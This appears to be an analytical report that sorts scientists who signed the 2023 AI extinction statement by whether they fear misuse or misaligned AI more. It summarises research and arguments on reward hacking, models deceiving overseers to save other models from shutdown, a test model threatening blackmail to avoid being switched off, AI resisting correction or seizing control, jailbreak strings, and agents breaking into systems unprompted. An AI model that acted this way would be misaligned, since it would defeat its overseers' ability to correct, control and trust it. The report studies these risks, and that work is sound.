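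For the same reason, a signatory who complains that AI models are opaque hasn't said which danger they fear. Alessandro Saffiotti, a roboticist at Örebro University in Sweden, warned that developers were building systems "beyond the level of complexity that we can understand and control". Taken alone, this sounds like a fear of losing control, but he added that people might use such systems in ways that directly affect human lives, which could also describe a hospital or bank relying on software it does not understand.

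WIRED's coverage of the study focused on how few respondents feared extinction. Its reporter, Will Knight, wrote that "relatively few were actually worried about AI posing a looming threat to humanity", as quoted by MIT News. The students' own claim was slightly weaker. They wrote that many interviewees were not *primarily* concerned about existential risk, so some of these interviewees may still have worried about it. The WIRED sentence also does not imply that the others feared attackers, since many of them talked about jobs, misinformation and careless companies.

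### Andrew Barto

The students spoke with Andrew Barto, one of the sixteen, on 27 April 2023, about a month before the extinction statement came out. Barto and Richard Sutton won the 2024 Turing Award for developing the foundations of reinforcement learning (ACM, 2025).

Barto described misalignment in terms of his own field, reinforcement learning. A designer has to specify what counts as success, and the system then searches for whatever behaviour scores highest. The students give the example of a racing game in which designers reward the system for points. Instead of finishing the race, it may drive in circles to collect the same coins as they reappear. "You ask for something, but not what you should have asked for," Barto said. He considered it a problem that designers don't know in advance which behaviour will score highest, and noted that he had discussed this in the last section of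 his textbook, drawing on the mathematician Norbert Wiener.

He was also worried about propagandists, who he thought would use AI to "manipulate the political landscape". He said a respectable journalist who gets something wrong will retract it, and he did not see how to get the same from a chatbot. Like Winfield, he objected to how companies release their products, arguing that a civil engineer with a new idea for a bridge does not simply build it and let the public try it out. He said it used to be exciting when a learning system did something unexpected in the laboratory, but that this was less appealing once the system was available to the whole world. He wanted strong regulation of industry, but not of research.

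Barto used the bridge comparison again when he won the Turing Award. "Releasing software to millions of people without safeguards is not good engineering practice," he told the Financial Times, as quoted by The Verge Today. According to heise's *Turing Award winners warn against current AI developments*, he also disapproved of the financial motives behind huge data centres. These remarks don't show whether misuse or misalignment worried him more, because "safeguards" could mean a filter that blocks criminal requests or a test for unintended behaviour.

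Barto therefore belongs in the class "both, without a ranking". This classification is based mainly on the 2023 interview, and his remarks of March 2025 give no reason to change it. He did not say that misalignment was worse than misuse. He explained misalignment most fully and had already written about it in his own book, which is some reason to class him as misalignment-first, but he was explaining the central difficulty of the field he helped to found. There is also a case for "neither", because propaganda is a modest danger next to extinction and his most persistent complaint was about careless engineering, but he did sign the extinction statement. Neither interview explains how he thought AI could cause extinction.

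### From the pause letter to the extinction statement

The students held most of their interviews in late April and early May 2023, before the extinction statement existed, so they could not have asked about it. The two texts also attracted somewhat different people. Meyer (2023), in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers*, noted that many leading figures who signed the extinction statement had not signed the pause letter. The head of an AI company would understandably prefer a sentence about priorities to a demand that he stop work for six months.

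The pause letter listed many worries and proposed a policy, so someone who cared only about jobs or propaganda could sign it for that reason. The May statement mentions no harm except extinction, so someone who considered talk of extinction a distraction had much less reason to sign it. The May signatories were probably more worried about extinction, on average, than the people Struckman and Kupiec interviewed, so WIRED's "relatively few" can't be assumed to apply to them.

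People can fear extinction for different reasons, and the study is more useful on this point. At least three of the people it quotes later appeared on the Center for AI Safety's list of signatories to the May statement: Barto, Isola and the philosopher Steve Petersen. Isola had told the students on 8 May, three weeks before the statement's launch, that weaponization worried him most. Petersen, who teaches at Niagara University, researches superintelligence and how to give AI systems the right values, which hints at a greater interest in misalignment. Barto mentioned both dangers. Three people are too few to estimate proportions, but at least one scientist who worried most about weaponization was willing to sign a statement about extinction.

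There appears to be no comparable survey of the people who signed in May. In a poll of the American public, 59% agreed with the sentence and 26% disagreed, but the poll did not survey the scientists whose signatures people cite.

The nearest large survey of experts covers AI researchers in general, not just signatories. *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, by Karanam, describes a University College London survey that asked researchers in more than 90 countries what worried them most about AI. The team sorted 3,718 free-text answers by hand. Malicious use was the most common worry, at 10.6%, compared with 4.0% for alignment and control and 3.4% for existential risk. One researcher who cited malicious use wrote, "I am not worried about super intelligent gone-rogue AI itself", and blamed the people who deploy much stupider systems for their own benefit.

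The team put another 9.9% of the answers in a category called "misuse", but these can't safely be added to the 10.6%. It defined misuse as incorrect or inappropriate use, which includes honest mistakes, yet its sample answer is about a powerful tool in "the wrong hands", which sounds like malice. Karanam acknowledges that few respondents said what kind of misuse they had in mind. As in the MIT study, many of the remaining answers were about neither danger. Misinformation made up 8.8%, jobs 7.1% and concentrated power 3.9%.

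Among AI researchers at large, then, malicious use is a more common main worry than misaligned systems. This may not be true of those who signed the May statement. The survey asked about worries of any size, so a researcher mainly concerned about fraud or fake news would count towards malicious use without expecting a catastrophe. Anyone who signed a sentence about extinction had a larger disaster in mind, or was willing to be seen as worried about one.

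## Which scientists put misuse first?

Six of the sixteen have backgrounds that make a misuse-first answer likely. Kevin Esvelt studies engineered pandemics, Dawn Song and Bruce Schneier work on computer security, and Martin Hellman is a cryptographer. Eric Horvitz has led a biosecurity project at Microsoft, and Martin Rees has warned about the abuse of biotechnology for more than twenty years. Of the six, only Esvelt fits the misuse-first class, and that is an inference from what he chooses to talk about.

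### Kevin Esvelt and engineered pandemics

Esvelt worries about AI because it makes an existing biological danger worse. He told 80,000 Hours that deliberate pandemics worried him in particular because "nature is not trying to kill us", whereas an attacker can look for our weak points. He expected scientists to eventually learn how to build pathogens that could "kill billions and set back civilisation by at least a century".

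Esvelt also argued that some people would use biological weapons. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo came to believe it had to bring about the apocalypse and put a trained virologist in charge of its search for them. Esvelt said the cult had access to few pathogens then, and that someone with the same training would have far more options today.

He thinks AI increases the number of people who could succeed. "AI democratizes competence," he said at a 2026 symposium at the MIT Media Lab, in a conversation that the podcast Pioneers of AI released as *What it means to be raised by AI*. He wants chatbots to answer questions about influenza only for influenza specialists. He also said that people, himself included, shouldn't be free to ask a model inventive questions across several fields unless the company has vetted them and logs every query.

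### Does AI lower the barriers?

People who want to cause a pandemic face several barriers. They need to know which pathogens could do it and get hold of one, and many companies that sell synthetic DNA screen orders for dangerous sequences. They also need laboratory skill, much of it "tacit knowledge" that biologists pick up through practice and seldom write down. Even experienced groups may struggle to turn a virus into a weapon, as the bioweapons expert Jens Kuhn explained in The New York Times' *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026). Health authorities might also notice the outbreak early enough to contain it.

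AI has probably done most to lower the first barrier. Esvelt and other scientists gave the newspaper more than a dozen chatbot conversations, some covering how to obtain genetic material and how to spread a pathogen. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google replied that the conversations did not contain enough detail for someone to cause harm. The newspaper showed the conversations to seven outside experts. One called some of the proposed strategies "remarkably creative and realistic", and Kuhn thought the logistical advice could help skilled biologists refine a plan.

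Screening of DNA orders was already weak. Esvelt (2025) reported in *Large Language Models and Biological Misuse*, slides for a committee of the California Assembly, that nearly all the suppliers his group tested had filled an order they should have questioned. He called society's vulnerability to pandemics "extremely concerning, independent of AI". Health systems also often identify a threat only after it has begun to spread, according to Harvard's Belfer Center, though the center thinks AI could help them notice sooner.

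Most of the argument is about laboratory skill. Researchers use "uplift" to mean the help a person gets from AI beyond what an ordinary internet search provides. To measure it, they have to compare people who have AI with people who do not, and the early demonstrations did not do this. In a classroom exercise in 2023, Esvelt had MIT students without a scientific background ask chatbots how someone might cause a pandemic. The chatbots answered many of their questions, which alarmed people. But the exercise only tested what information chatbots would provide, and nobody tried to carry out the instructions. The models are also long out of date.

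A second MIT exercise that November involved twenty students and PhDs from technical fields. Esvelt acknowledges in his slides that it had no control group using only the internet. Two studies from January 2024 included such a group. OpenAI gave fifty biology PhDs and fifty students an hour of research tasks, and those with GPT-4 did not do significantly better than those with the internet alone. The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, had small teams spend up to seven weeks planning an attack on paper and also found no significant difference.

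Esvelt accepted that uplift had "arguably" been small in early 2024. He suggested the models still made too many mistakes and people had not yet learned to get useful answers from them. In May 2025 he predicted "substantial uplift" within one to three years if progress continued at the same rate.

In his slides, he cited a written test that supports him, in which leading chatbots answered difficult questions about laboratory protocols. ChatGPT outperformed 94% of expert virologists. But answering a question about an experiment is different from being able to do it. Gustavo Palacios, a virologist at Mount Sinai in Manhattan, compared a virus to a Swiss watch and asked whether an amateur could take one apart and put it back together.

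Hong and colleagues tested this more directly in a randomised laboratory trial of 153 novices, published in February 2026. They found no significant benefit from AI on the main outcome. This is the best evidence so far against the claim that a chatbot can turn a beginner into a bioweapons maker, but a trial of that size could miss a modest benefit. The trial also used models from mid-2025, which much more capable ones have since replaced, and there appears to be no comparable trial with 2026 models.

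The trial is also weak evidence about people who already have some training. Palacios told The New York Times that he worried about experienced actors using AI, and Kuhn's comments were also about skilled biologists. Such people might need a chatbot only to fill a few gaps. The evidence gives Esvelt good reason to worry about a trained attacker, but so far much less reason to worry about a novice.

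### Is Esvelt misuse-first?

Esvelt's class depends on how he compares misuse with loss of control, not on whether he is right about uplift. His most recent statement comes from the 2026 symposium, where he shared the stage with Max Tegmark, the chair of the Future of Life Institute. Tegmark said that people were closer to building superintelligence than to knowing how to control it. When the moderator asked Esvelt an open question about what it would mean to be "raised by AI", he began talking about engineered viruses within about a minute.

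Esvelt also disagreed mildly with Tegmark, who disliked the idea of a superintelligent "nanny". Esvelt said he would support AI systems that help people put guardrails on dangerous technologies, and compared them to a child's safety seat. Someone who feared loss of control most would probably be slower to suggest this.

Near the end, Tegmark criticised people who want to build superintelligence first and hope for the best. Esvelt then asked whether parents would send a child to a camp with "a 1 percent risk of death" and, if not, why take such a risk with society. He seems to have been agreeing with Tegmark, so he probably takes loss of control seriously as well.

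Esvelt's scariest example, mirror life, is hard to classify as misuse or misalignment. Mirror life would consist of organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary living things. Esvelt thinks our immune systems would not recognise these organisms and that they "would probably kill us all". A terrorist could make them on purpose, but Esvelt seemed at least as worried about scientists who found the idea too interesting to resist. If those scientists used AI and caused a disaster by accident, it would be neither misuse nor misalignment.

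On balance, Esvelt belongs in the misuse-first class. When he had a free choice of subject, he talked about what people could do with biology, and he has done the same in other settings for years. But people usually invite him because he is a biologist, which weakens this inference. If the classification required an explicit comparison, he would fall under "both, without a ranking". He has ties to effective altruist funders and has also consulted for Anthropic and OpenAI.

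### Eric Horvitz and the screening of DNA orders

Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, signed the extinction statement in 2023. That autumn, he began to wonder whether someone could use open-source AI tools to redesign a toxin so that screening software would no longer recognise it, according to Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project*. The software looks for sequences that resemble known dangers, but a protein with a different sequence may still do the same job, much as a paraphrased sentence keeps its meaning.

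Horvitz and his colleagues tested the idea in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Science, 2025). Thousands of redesigned variants got through the screening. The team then spent ten months on a fix and distributed it to DNA suppliers around the world, according to Microsoft's interview with Horvitz, *Researchers find and help fix a hidden biosecurity threat*.

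The study shows that AI can weaken a barrier people had relied on, and that defenders can repair it if they find the weakness first. The team worked entirely by computer simulation, so we do not know how many of the redesigned toxins would have been poisonous. Toxins also do not spread from person to person, so even a very bad attack of this kind would differ from the pandemics Esvelt describes.

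Horvitz clearly had misuse in mind. The Tech (2025), MIT's student newspaper, described the danger as an angry scientist or violent organisation releasing a toxin that kills millions, and reported that he considered this more than science fiction. Horvitz wrote in *When AI Meets Biology*, a 6 October 2025 post on Microsoft's research site, that AI tools for biology "may lower barriers to designing harmful toxins or pathogens".

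These statements come from a project about DNA screening, where he had little reason to discuss machines that resist shutdown. They show that he takes misuse seriously enough to have spent about two years on it, but that work can't establish which danger he thinks is worse. His classification therefore remains open, though he leans towards misuse-first. A statement from him about loss of control could confirm or overturn that.

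### Dawn Song and the balance between attack and defence

Song's main argument about misuse is that AI will help attackers more than defenders for some time. Song (2025) made this argument in a November talk, *Frontier AI in Cybersecurity*, where she said she believed cybersecurity would be "one of the biggest AI risk domains".

She began with what AI systems can already do. Her team built a test, BountyBench, from forty real "bug bounties", the rewards software developers pay people for reporting security flaws. AI agents had to find each flaw, exploit it, and fix it. They solved many of the tasks, which would have earned tens of thousands of dollars.

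A second test, CyberGym, uses more than 1,500 known flaws in nearly 200 widely used open-source programs. The agent has to produce an input that triggers each flaw. Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model from the spring of 2025, succeeded on about 18% of them in a single attempt, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 managed about 28% that September. When Anthropic gave the newer model thirty attempts at each flaw, its success rate rose to about 67%. An attacker can usually try again, so the higher figure is perhaps more realistic.

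Song's agents also found 35 previously unknown flaws, often for a few dollars each. Developers had run automated tests on this software for years without finding them.

Defenders could use the same agents to find and fix flaws, and developers have repaired a number of those Song's team reported. Song nevertheless expects attackers to gain more in the near term, because they need only one flaw that works while defenders have to fix all of them. Fixes also take time to reach users, and she cited an estimate that hospitals take 471 days on average to install one. If AI cuts the time needed to find a flaw from months to hours, but hospitals still take more than a year to install the fix, attackers have longer to exploit the flaw.

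She proposes writing software without such flaws, which would leave attackers little to gain from tools that find them. AI could help programmers prove mathematically that a program does what it should, which is too laborious to do by hand for most software.

Other researchers broadly share Song's view of the near term. *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (Potter, Guo and colleagues, 2025), which she co-authored, combined benchmark results, a literature review and an expert survey. It found that attackers already use AI widely while its use in defence remains limited, and the experts expected the attackers' advantage to continue but gradually narrow. The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026), which is independent of her group, also concludes that advances in AI are likely to favour attackers in the near term. *Tipping the Scales* (2025), from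 the Washington think tank CNAS, is a little more cautious. It notes that AI has traditionally helped defenders but that new developments "could change this dynamic".

Song's argument is strong evidence that AI will make cyberattacks cheaper and more common, but it is weaker as an argument about extinction. Patients may die if an attack disables a hospital's computers, but to end humanity an attacker would need to reach something much more dangerous, such as nuclear weapons, and Song did not describe how that might happen. She called cybersecurity one of the biggest risk domains, but did not say it was the biggest or the one most likely to kill everybody.

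She also takes misaligned systems seriously. In April 2026 her team reported that leading AI models would sometimes deceive their overseers to save another model from shutdown, and she called this "just the tip of the iceberg", according to Kahn's (2026) Fortune article *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*. That July she signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which is mainly about loss of control. She sat with Bengio and Russell on the steering committee of *Singapore Consensus 2026* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a report linked to an international meeting on AI safety.

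Song therefore belongs under "both, without a ranking". Readers would probably have called her misuse-first from her work on cyberattacks alone, and might have called her misalignment-first from the Fortune interview alone.

### Martin Rees and Martin Hellman

Rees is an astronomer who became one of the best-known writers on global catastrophe. In his 2003 book *Our Final Century*, he warned that small groups, or even individuals, would soon be able to cause enormous harm with biotechnology. He later bet the psychologist Steven Pinker that "bioterror or bioerror" would cause a million casualties in a single event by the end of 2020. This suggests sympathy with the misuse-first view, but the bet was not about AI, and a laboratory accident would also have won it for him.

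Hellman helped invent public-key cryptography, which lets strangers communicate securely over an open network, and he has spent decades warning about nuclear war. His background might make him more alert to people who misuse technology, but it could equally make him worry about complicated systems failing by accident, since accidents and false alarms are a large part of the nuclear danger.

Their views about other technologies aren't enough to classify either man, so both remain open here, which is different from having "no usable record". Someone who has long worried about nuclear war may have signed the May 2023 sentence simply because it compared AI risk to nuclear war.

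### Why did Bruce Schneier sign?

Schneier certainly signed because of the comparison to pandemics and nuclear war. On 1 June 2023, two days after the statement came out, he published *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* on his blog. Headlines about experts warning of extinction had surprised him. "I actually don't think that AI poses a risk to human extinction," he wrote. He thought the risk was similar to that of pandemics and nuclear war, which he described as "worth taking seriously, but not something to panic over", and he had believed the statement meant the same.

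Schneier explained that he had put pandemics, nuclear weapons and AI "in the same bucket". He thought it was a "really low bar" to ask society to spend as much effort on AI as on future pandemics. He admitted that he should have paid attention to the word "extinction" and that he should learn not to sign group statements. A LessWrong commenter called the post "something like a retraction", which is about right, although Schneier did not take back the comparison.

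Schneier used the word "misaligned" in the post to describe the incentives of people and institutions, not the goals of AI systems. He quoted a talk he had given that spring, in which he argued that humanity was becoming too powerful for its systems of government. With technologies such as AI, synthetic biology and nuclear weapons, he said, "misaligned incentives and hacking can have catastrophic consequences for society". For example, a company might profit from releasing an unsafe product while everyone else bears the risk.

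Bruce Schneier arguably put misuse first, since he mentioned hacking as a route to catastrophe. He quoted a passage from his 2018 book *Click Here to Kill Everybody* that played down the fear of AI, but added that we should worry about catastrophic risk from AI and robots. He wrote that they act directly on the physical world and are vulnerable to "class breaks", in which one flaw lets an attacker defeat every system of the same kind. Someone who hacked one driverless car could in principle hack every car of that model. He also agreed with Seth Lazar, Jeremy Howard and Arvind Narayanan that runaway AI was still some way off.

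But he gave more attention to other kinds of harm. He agreed with the same writers that society should give more weight to urgent risks, because AI was already causing harm and would worsen inequality. They also feared that "power-hungry governments and unscrupulous corporations" would use it to undermine freedom. A government that uses AI to spy on its citizens is misusing it, but inequality and corporate power are structural harms. Even "hacking" is ambiguous in a talk about government, because it could include exploiting legal loopholes as well as breaking into computers.

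Schneier therefore belongs under "neither". He rejected the claim that AI could cause extinction, which is enough to put him there, and he never said that attackers were a greater danger than misaligned machines. Counting him as misuse-first would misread his general concern about technology and power as a specific fear of AI-assisted attacks. This classification rests on a June 2023 post, though, and his later endorsement of a 2025 book on AI extinction may mean he has changed his mind.

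## Which scientists put misaligned systems first?

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell are among the most often cited signatories, and they give the May 2023 sentence much of its authority. Their longer statements put all three in the misalignment-first class, fairly clearly for Russell and Hinton and less so for Bengio. All three have also warned about bioweapons, cyberattacks or propaganda, so it is easy to find a quotation in which any of them seems to fear attackers more than machines that escape control.

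### Russell and the King Midas problem

Russell (2023), in *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing*, starts from the definition of machine intelligence his field has used since its early days. Under this definition, a machine is intelligent to the extent that researchers can expect its actions to achieve its objectives, which people supply. For example, a programmer defines checkmate, and the chess program looks for a way to reach it.

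Problems arise when the objective leaves out something people care about. King Midas asked for everything he touched to turn to gold, and then could not eat. Russell's modern example is the software that picks posts for social media users, which companies train to maximise clicks. It can get more clicks by learning what people like, or by making their tastes more extreme and therefore easier to predict. This could polarise the public even if nobody at the company wanted it to. Russell admitted that the evidence was limited to theory and simulations, because the companies had not let researchers run large experiments.

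A program that picks posts can't do much about an engineer who wants to change it, but Russell argued that a more intelligent system could. It might foresee that people would interfere with its objective, and act first by acquiring resources or deceiving them about its intentions. It could do this without hating anyone or having a body. Russell pointed out that AI systems could already send email, order synthetic DNA online and hire people to carry out tasks.

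Russell thought that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, made the problem worse because nobody writes down their objectives. They learn to imitate human writing, and because people usually write with a goal, such as selling something or winning an argument, a model might pick up the goals along with the words. His example was an early version of GPT-4 in Microsoft's search engine, which called itself Sydney and spent pages telling a journalist that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. This is suggestive, but Sydney may only have been continuing a familiar kind of love story. Russell's firmer point about these models was that "we have no idea what internal goals they have acquired".

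He took misuse seriously too. He described a drug-discovery system that researchers had redirected to find toxic molecules, and that proposed forty thousand of them in less than six hours. He also cited Kevin Esvelt's classroom exercise with chatbots and pandemics. He wrote that systems that give guidance on biological and chemical weapons "are unacceptable and cannot be allowed to remain in the market". This passage is the best evidence for calling him misuse-first, but he used exactly the same words a few paragraphs later about chatbots that defame people, so the wording doesn't show that he considered weapons guidance the worst danger.

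Russell listed biological weapons among the risks of existing systems, but mentioned human extinction only in connection with control. In his executive summary, he warned that achieving AI as capable as humans without knowing how to control it could end in extinction, and he did not mention bioweapons.

Russell took the May 2023 sentence to be about loss of control. He quoted Alan Turing's 1951 prediction that machines would at some stage take control, complained that people had long ignored the warning, and cited the sentence as an example of how they had begun to listen. He mentioned that the other two witnesses had also signed it, but his interpretation doesn't show how they or anyone else understood it.

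In 2023 Russell doubted that larger models alone would match human intelligence, and he thought several breakthroughs were still missing. He did not find this reassuring, because breakthroughs can come suddenly. In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed atomic power as "moonshine", and Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction the next morning. Some of the weaknesses Russell listed have since shrunk. He wrote that language models had difficulty with complex plans, but Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) report in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that the best systems now complete AI research tasks that take human experts hours to days.

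Russell's later public position is consistent with his 2023 testimony. In October 2025 he signed the call to prohibit superintelligence, which he described as a demand for adequate safety measures, since the developers themselves believed the technology had a significant chance of causing human extinction. His classification still rests mainly on the testimony, which is much more detailed.

### What did Hinton want to warn about?

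Hinton spent his career at the University of Toronto and Google, and shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks. He left Google in the spring of 2023 and spoke to The New York Times on 1 May. He said at that time that he doubted anyone could "prevent the bad actors from using it for bad things", and the remark has been quoted ever since. TechRadar's *Quote of the day by computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton on AI* repeated it in August 2026. Rogelberg (2026), in *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies aren’t concerned with the AI endgame*, treats his fear of bad actors as part of the reason he left.

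Hinton was already talking about control that spring and summer, although this sentence alone would put him in the misuse-first class. Russell's testimony quotes him as saying that companies should not scale up their systems further "until they have understood whether they can control it". Știrile ProTV's *„Nașul inteligenței artificiale”, Geoffrey Hinton* recalls another warning from 2023, that people would be in trouble if AI systems became intent on gaining more and more control.

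In an interview with Zhao (2025), *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover*, Hinton said he had planned to retire at 75 anyway but timed his departure so that he could speak freely. When Zhao asked which truth he had most wanted to tell the world, he replied, "I wanted to warn about the risks of super-intelligent AI taking control." He said that misuse of AI causes many kinds of "more urgent" risks, but that people did not seem to understand the risk of a takeover very well.

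He was recalling his motives two and a half years later, and people tend to tidy up such memories, but his 2023 remarks about control make the account believable. Another problem is that he said he chose the subject because the public was unaware of it. A scientist might talk most about a danger her audience has overlooked, even if she thinks another is just as bad.

In his Nobel banquet speech in December 2024, Geoffrey Hinton separated misuse from loss of control. He began with short-term risks, most of them misuse: governments using AI for mass surveillance, criminals using it for phishing, and people who might soon use it to create terrible viruses. He asked governments to deal with these urgently. He then described a longer-term threat, which he called existential, from digital beings more intelligent than us. He said we had no idea whether we could stay in control of them.

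#### The argument from sub-goals

Hinton's argument for that second threat begins with AI agents, systems that act in the world instead of only answering questions. To be useful, an agent has to break a task into steps. He told Zhao that if you want to go to America, you first have to get to an airport, which is a "sub-goal". Companies therefore have to let agents create their own sub-goals.

Some sub-goals help with almost any task. An agent can't finish a task if it no longer exists, so a sufficiently intelligent agent will work out that it should stay in existence, even though nobody told it to. Hinton thinks a superintelligent system will seek more control for similar reasons. As evidence, he described an experiment in which an AI model learned that an engineer might switch it off and saw emails suggesting the engineer was having an affair. The model threatened to reveal the affair.

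The researchers had arranged for the model to find those emails, so the experiment shows what a model can do under pressure but gives little evidence of how often this would happen in ordinary use. Hinton's argument also needs the claim that nobody knows how to reliably train an agent to value obedience above survival, since an agent trained that way could recognise that survival is useful and still accept being switched off.

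Finally, he argues that people could not stop a much more intelligent system that wanted to take over. When someone suggests an off switch, he replies that the system could persuade the person in charge of it not to use it. He concludes that safety depends on building systems that do not want control. He suggests giving them something like a mother's instinct to care for her baby. He says a baby's control over its mother is the only case he knows of in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one.

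Hinton told Zhao that talk of "alignment" confused him, because people disagree about what is right and an AI system can't match conflicting values. The system he fears is still misaligned in the sense this report uses.

#### Ten to twenty per cent

Rogelberg describes Hinton's well-known figure of 10% to 20% as his estimate of the chance that AI will wipe out humans after superintelligence is developed. The estimate is therefore conditional on superintelligence being built. If the chance of that ever happening were 50%, Hinton's figure would imply an overall risk of 5% to 10%.

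The figure also does not separate the two dangers, since AI could "wipe out humans" by itself or because somebody told it to. He has not put a comparable number on misuse. The figure does show that he regards extinction as a real possibility, but he would probably not want anyone to rely on the exact numbers, as he told Zhao that on this subject "we're all just making guesses".

#### Does he rank the two?

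In Zhao's interview, she asked him whether the greater danger was AI defying humans or humans surrendering too much control, and he answered that it would be "AI grabbing the control". Misuse was not one of the options, so his answer cannot show that he ranks it lower.

Hinton's other statements are stronger evidence. In the same interview, he defined "the existential threat" as "the threat of AI itself taking over". In September 2026, *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) reported his view that AI could end humanity with no bad actor involved, because its own sub-goals might make it "want to get rid of people". Hinton told Rogelberg that there was "a big distinction" between the risk of people misusing AI, which was "already here", and the risk of AI itself becoming a bad actor. He sees misuse as the earlier danger but links extinction only to AI systems out of control.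 Because signatories are classed by the worst danger rather than the soonest, he is misalignment-first.

It is harder to tell from his most recent interviews whether he puts misuse or misalignment first. In November 2026 he told The Guardian that AI might cause a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl that year or the next. According to Portfolio's *Vérfagyasztó figyelmeztetés a Nobel-díjas tudóstól* (2026), he had in mind something like an AI attack that blacks out the power grid or paralyses the financial system for a week. That sounds like misuse, but he compared it with the Hugging Face break-in, which OpenAI's agents carried out without anyone ordering them to. He called that break-in the equivalent of the smaller nuclear accident at Three Mile Island. He also thought the world would recover from a Chernobyl-scale AI disaster.

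In the same interview he said that failing to manage the risks would lead to a huge gap between rich and poor, mass unemployment and a broken society, all of which are structural harms. With Zhao, too, he had begun with unemployment when asked for the worst possible future. He said it would lead to fascism in the West, and only then came to AI that nobody can control and that leaves us "either extinct or irrelevant". He clearly fears more than one thing, but the order in which he lists his fears is weak evidence of which he puts first, and both Portfolio and Știrile ProTV summarise another newspaper's interview in translation. That same month, the lecture series named after him was about the alignment problem and how little time is left to solve it, as Field (2026) reported in *'Sock puppets'*. His classification therefore stays the same.

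### Has Bengio changed his emphasis?

Bengio's July 2023 testimony put him narrowly in the misalignment-first class. Nine days later, *NAIAC written statement by Yoshua Bengio* (2023) summarised his views for a committee that advises the US government on AI. He expected misuse to threaten democracy and national security within one to three years. Loss of control might follow in as little as five years, "with great uncertainty". It was the only item on his list that he linked to existential risk.

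In December 2023 he gave a fuller argument to a Senate forum. Bengio described three ways in which an AI system could end up with a harmful goal:

- Someone gives it one on purpose. A few researchers had said publicly that they would like AI to replace humanity, and such a person could tell a powerful system to put its own survival first.
- The developer's safeguards fail. Researchers had found a string of characters that made ChatGPT answer any question, including questions about building weapons.
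- Training teaches the wrong lesson. Developers reward a system for good behaviour because they can't write down human morality as a formula. A capable system might come to value the reward itself, and take control from its operators so that it can reward itself.

However this happens, the system has a reason to resist anyone who tries to correct it. Bengio thought it could win people's trust, deceive decision-makers and copy itself around the world like a computer worm. It could also plant security flaws in financial systems or communication networks, so that switching it off would be very damaging.

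He also described a slower route that does not require AI to rebel. If AI makes decisions faster and more cheaply than people do, a company that keeps humans in charge will fall behind its competitors. Organisations may hand over one decision after another until people no longer understand or supervise what is going on.

Bengio called alignment the first of two "core challenges". The second was political, because even if people knew how to control AI, someone could use it to gain economic, political or military dominance. He wrote that superhuman abilities "in the wrong hands" could cause catastrophic harm. He weighted the two risks more evenly here than in his August statement. He opened with loss of control and gave it more space, but the forum's official subject included alignment and "doomsday scenarios", so the order is weak evidence of his priorities.

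#### LawZero and the Davos interview

Bengio's work since then has mostly been about misalignment. "For the last three years I've been really concerned about this misalignment issue," he said on the World Economic Forum's podcast at Davos in January 2026. He said his worry began in January 2023, after he spent some time with ChatGPT. He had read the arguments before, but they affected him only when he thought about his one-year-old grandchild. He wondered whether the boy would have a life in twenty years and whether he would live in a democracy.

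LawZero, the non-profit he founded, is trying to build what he calls Scientist AI. Its only aim would be to give truthful answers, so in theory it would have no goals of its own to defend. Developers could first use it to check other systems. Before an AI agent acted, Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the action would cause harm, and block the action if the probability exceeded a limit that people had set. With a limit of 1%, it would block an action with an estimated 3% chance of harm.

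Bengio was already worried about misalignment in 2023, two years before LawZero existed. A sceptic might say that he now has an interest in keeping people worried, because he has LawZero to fund and promote. The Canadian and German governments awarded it 300 million Canadian dollars in September 2026.

Bengio's Davos interview also contains the best evidence against classifying him as misalignment-first. He said misalignment probably had a technical solution, but he was less optimistic about the politics of AI, which he called "the thing that I'm more worried about". Even if developers learned to build safe systems, he said, people could still misuse AI "to grab power", for instance through new weapons or by manipulating public opinion. It could help a dictatorship entrench itself in one country or even over the whole planet.

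There are two reasons not to read this as putting misuse first, although on a strict reading it does. He was comparing a problem he thought he knew how to solve with one he did not, rather than comparing the damage each would do if unsolved. He also meant more than misuse by "politics". He worried that people who knew how to make AI safe would not bother because they were competing with one another, which could easily result in a misaligned system.

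Still, his emphasis seems to have moved. In December 2023 he told senators that nobody had yet developed the technology to align powerful AI. By January 2026 he had a design he believed in, so he worried relatively more about the people who might control the technology. His reason was that people "compete with each other and sometimes they're not really empathic".

By September Bengio was again focusing on the AI systems themselves. The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026) reported an interview with the news agency AFP, in which he saw autonomous action by AI agents as the "central threat", in AFP's words. He warned that AI "might not even need human beings anymore" to act in the physical world, and that one extreme outcome could be "the destruction of humanity". He gave the interview two months after the Hugging Face break-in, which had probably made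 this the obvious subject.

Bengio belongs in the misalignment-first class as of September 2026, though his classification is the least certain of the three. He has worked on misalignment for years and connects it with the end of humanity. Someone who gives full weight to the Davos remark could reasonably put him under "both, without a ranking".

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which he chaired, is a poor guide to what he personally fears most. A chair has to describe the evidence in terms the group can accept, and this report has more than ninety named authors, including Arvind Narayanan, who has argued that runaway AI is still some way off. Chan and colleagues cite the report on biological and cyber attacks and job losses as well as on loss of control.

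### The paper on an intelligence explosion

In September 2026, Hinton and Bengio both put their names to a 22-author paper by Chan and colleagues on what might happen if AI systems take over AI research. They fear an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems improve their successors so quickly that years of progress take months or less.

AI systems that are good at research effectively enlarge the research workforce. They help build better systems, which enlarge it further. But each new discovery tends to be harder than the last. The paper summarizes the balance between these two effects in a number, *r*. If *r* is below 1, the growing difficulty outweighs the growing workforce, and progress fades after full automation. If *r* is exactly 1, progress continues at the same pace, and if it is above 1, progress speeds up.

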